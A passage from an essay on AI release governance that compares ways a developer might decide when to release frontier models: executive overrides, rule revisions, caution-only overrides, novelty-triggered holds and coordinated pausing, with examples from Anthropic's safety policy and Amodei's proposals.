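A defender could reply that the patients on the ward all have the same injury, whereas each new AI model is exceptional in its own way, so there is no better rule to find. That may be true of rules that predict harm, but a rule can be useful without predicting anything. Criminal cases differ in many ways, and courts have no table showing how often similar defendants are guilty. They still follow fixed rules about who must prove the case, what counts as evidence and what happens if the jury is unsure. A developer can similarly decide in advance not to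 release a model until somebody has made a convincing case for its safety, and name the people who have to be convinced.

Such a rule still requires judgement, because somebody has to decide whether the case is convincing. The rule determines what happens when they can't tell, a situation Anthropic's staff have often been in.

### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep the thresholds and let a senior official override them in either direction for a particular model. This is quick, and the official can use what staff have learned from working with the model. The great weakness is that nobody could tell whether the overrides were right, and the company making them would profit from those that allowed a release. A developer that wanted this power could at least publish its reasons and its risk estimate before each release. Written reasons can help others find mistakes, as when US probation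 officers' explanations showed that many of their overrides counted the same fact twice.

Revising the rule between cases is better in principle, because a revision applies to every later model and outsiders can examine it. But revision can be slow. Karnofsky began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and waited a year for it. Revision can also be too quick. Anthropic's policy page shows four more revisions in the 134 days after version 3.0. One of them, which rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, took effect on 26 May, two weeks before the company released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had pointed out the problem with the old wording in April, so the timing may be a coincidence. But when a company revises its rule about as often as it releases models, a revision can have the same effect as an override.

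A delay would help separate the two. A company could apply a stricter threshold immediately, but apply a looser one only to models it starts training after the change. It would then have to apply a threshold it knew was wrong to one more model, which seems tolerable if that threshold is too cautious.

The third remedy allows overrides only towards caution, as US nuclear regulation does in an emergency. Anthropic's November pause on general releases would be allowed under this remedy. CyberScoop quotes Amodei as saying that the company's misuse filters weren't yet good enough for more capable models, and nobody had to show that a threshold required the pause.

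Anthropic objects that holding back isn't always the cautious choice. If a careful developer stops and its rivals don't, the least careful companies may end up in front. A developer with a three-month lead would lose about half of it in a six-week delay. Amodei also rejects a general halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The objection is serious for a halt of a year or more by one company. But if developers may count a release's effect on the race as part of caution, almost any release can qualify as cautious. The remedy works only if caution is defined narrowly as fewer users, stronger safeguards or a later date for the model in question. It also permits caution without requiring it, so a company can still choose to trust its favourable test scores.

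A rule could create that duty by delaying the release of any model unlike those already assessed until somebody has assessed the differences. Novelty would then trigger the rule instead of being a reason to set it aside. Amodei has proposed something similar for research inside companies. Nolan reports that Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and that Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The wait would begin without anyone having to prove that the new model is dangerous.

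Almost every leading model is new in some way. Suppose the rule delays the release of any model that beats the previous record on the Epoch Capabilities Index by five points. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, this would happen 2.8 times a year. If each delay lasted 60 to 90 days, the world's most capable model would be on hold for 168 to 252 days a year. A ten-point trigger would halve that, but a developer could avoid it through a series of smaller releases, unless the rule compared each model with the last one fully assessed. A single index would also miss a model with an ordinary score but unusual behaviour.

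People would therefore have to decide which differences count, and the pressure that Karnofsky describes would shift to that decision. It should do less damage there, because it is much easier to check whether a model has gained five points or was trained with a new method than whether it would significantly help somebody make a weapon.

A hold puts a developer at less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to wait too. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its work. Other developers are notified and pause related work, and everyone resumes only after somebody has analysed the danger and put precautions in place. A failed test triggers the pause, but novelty could serve equally well as the trigger. In the first of the scheme's four versions, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure,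 which would do little to restrain a developer that didn't mind criticism. Amodei's proposed legislation would put speed limits into law, so American developers, at least, would have to wait regardless of public pressure.
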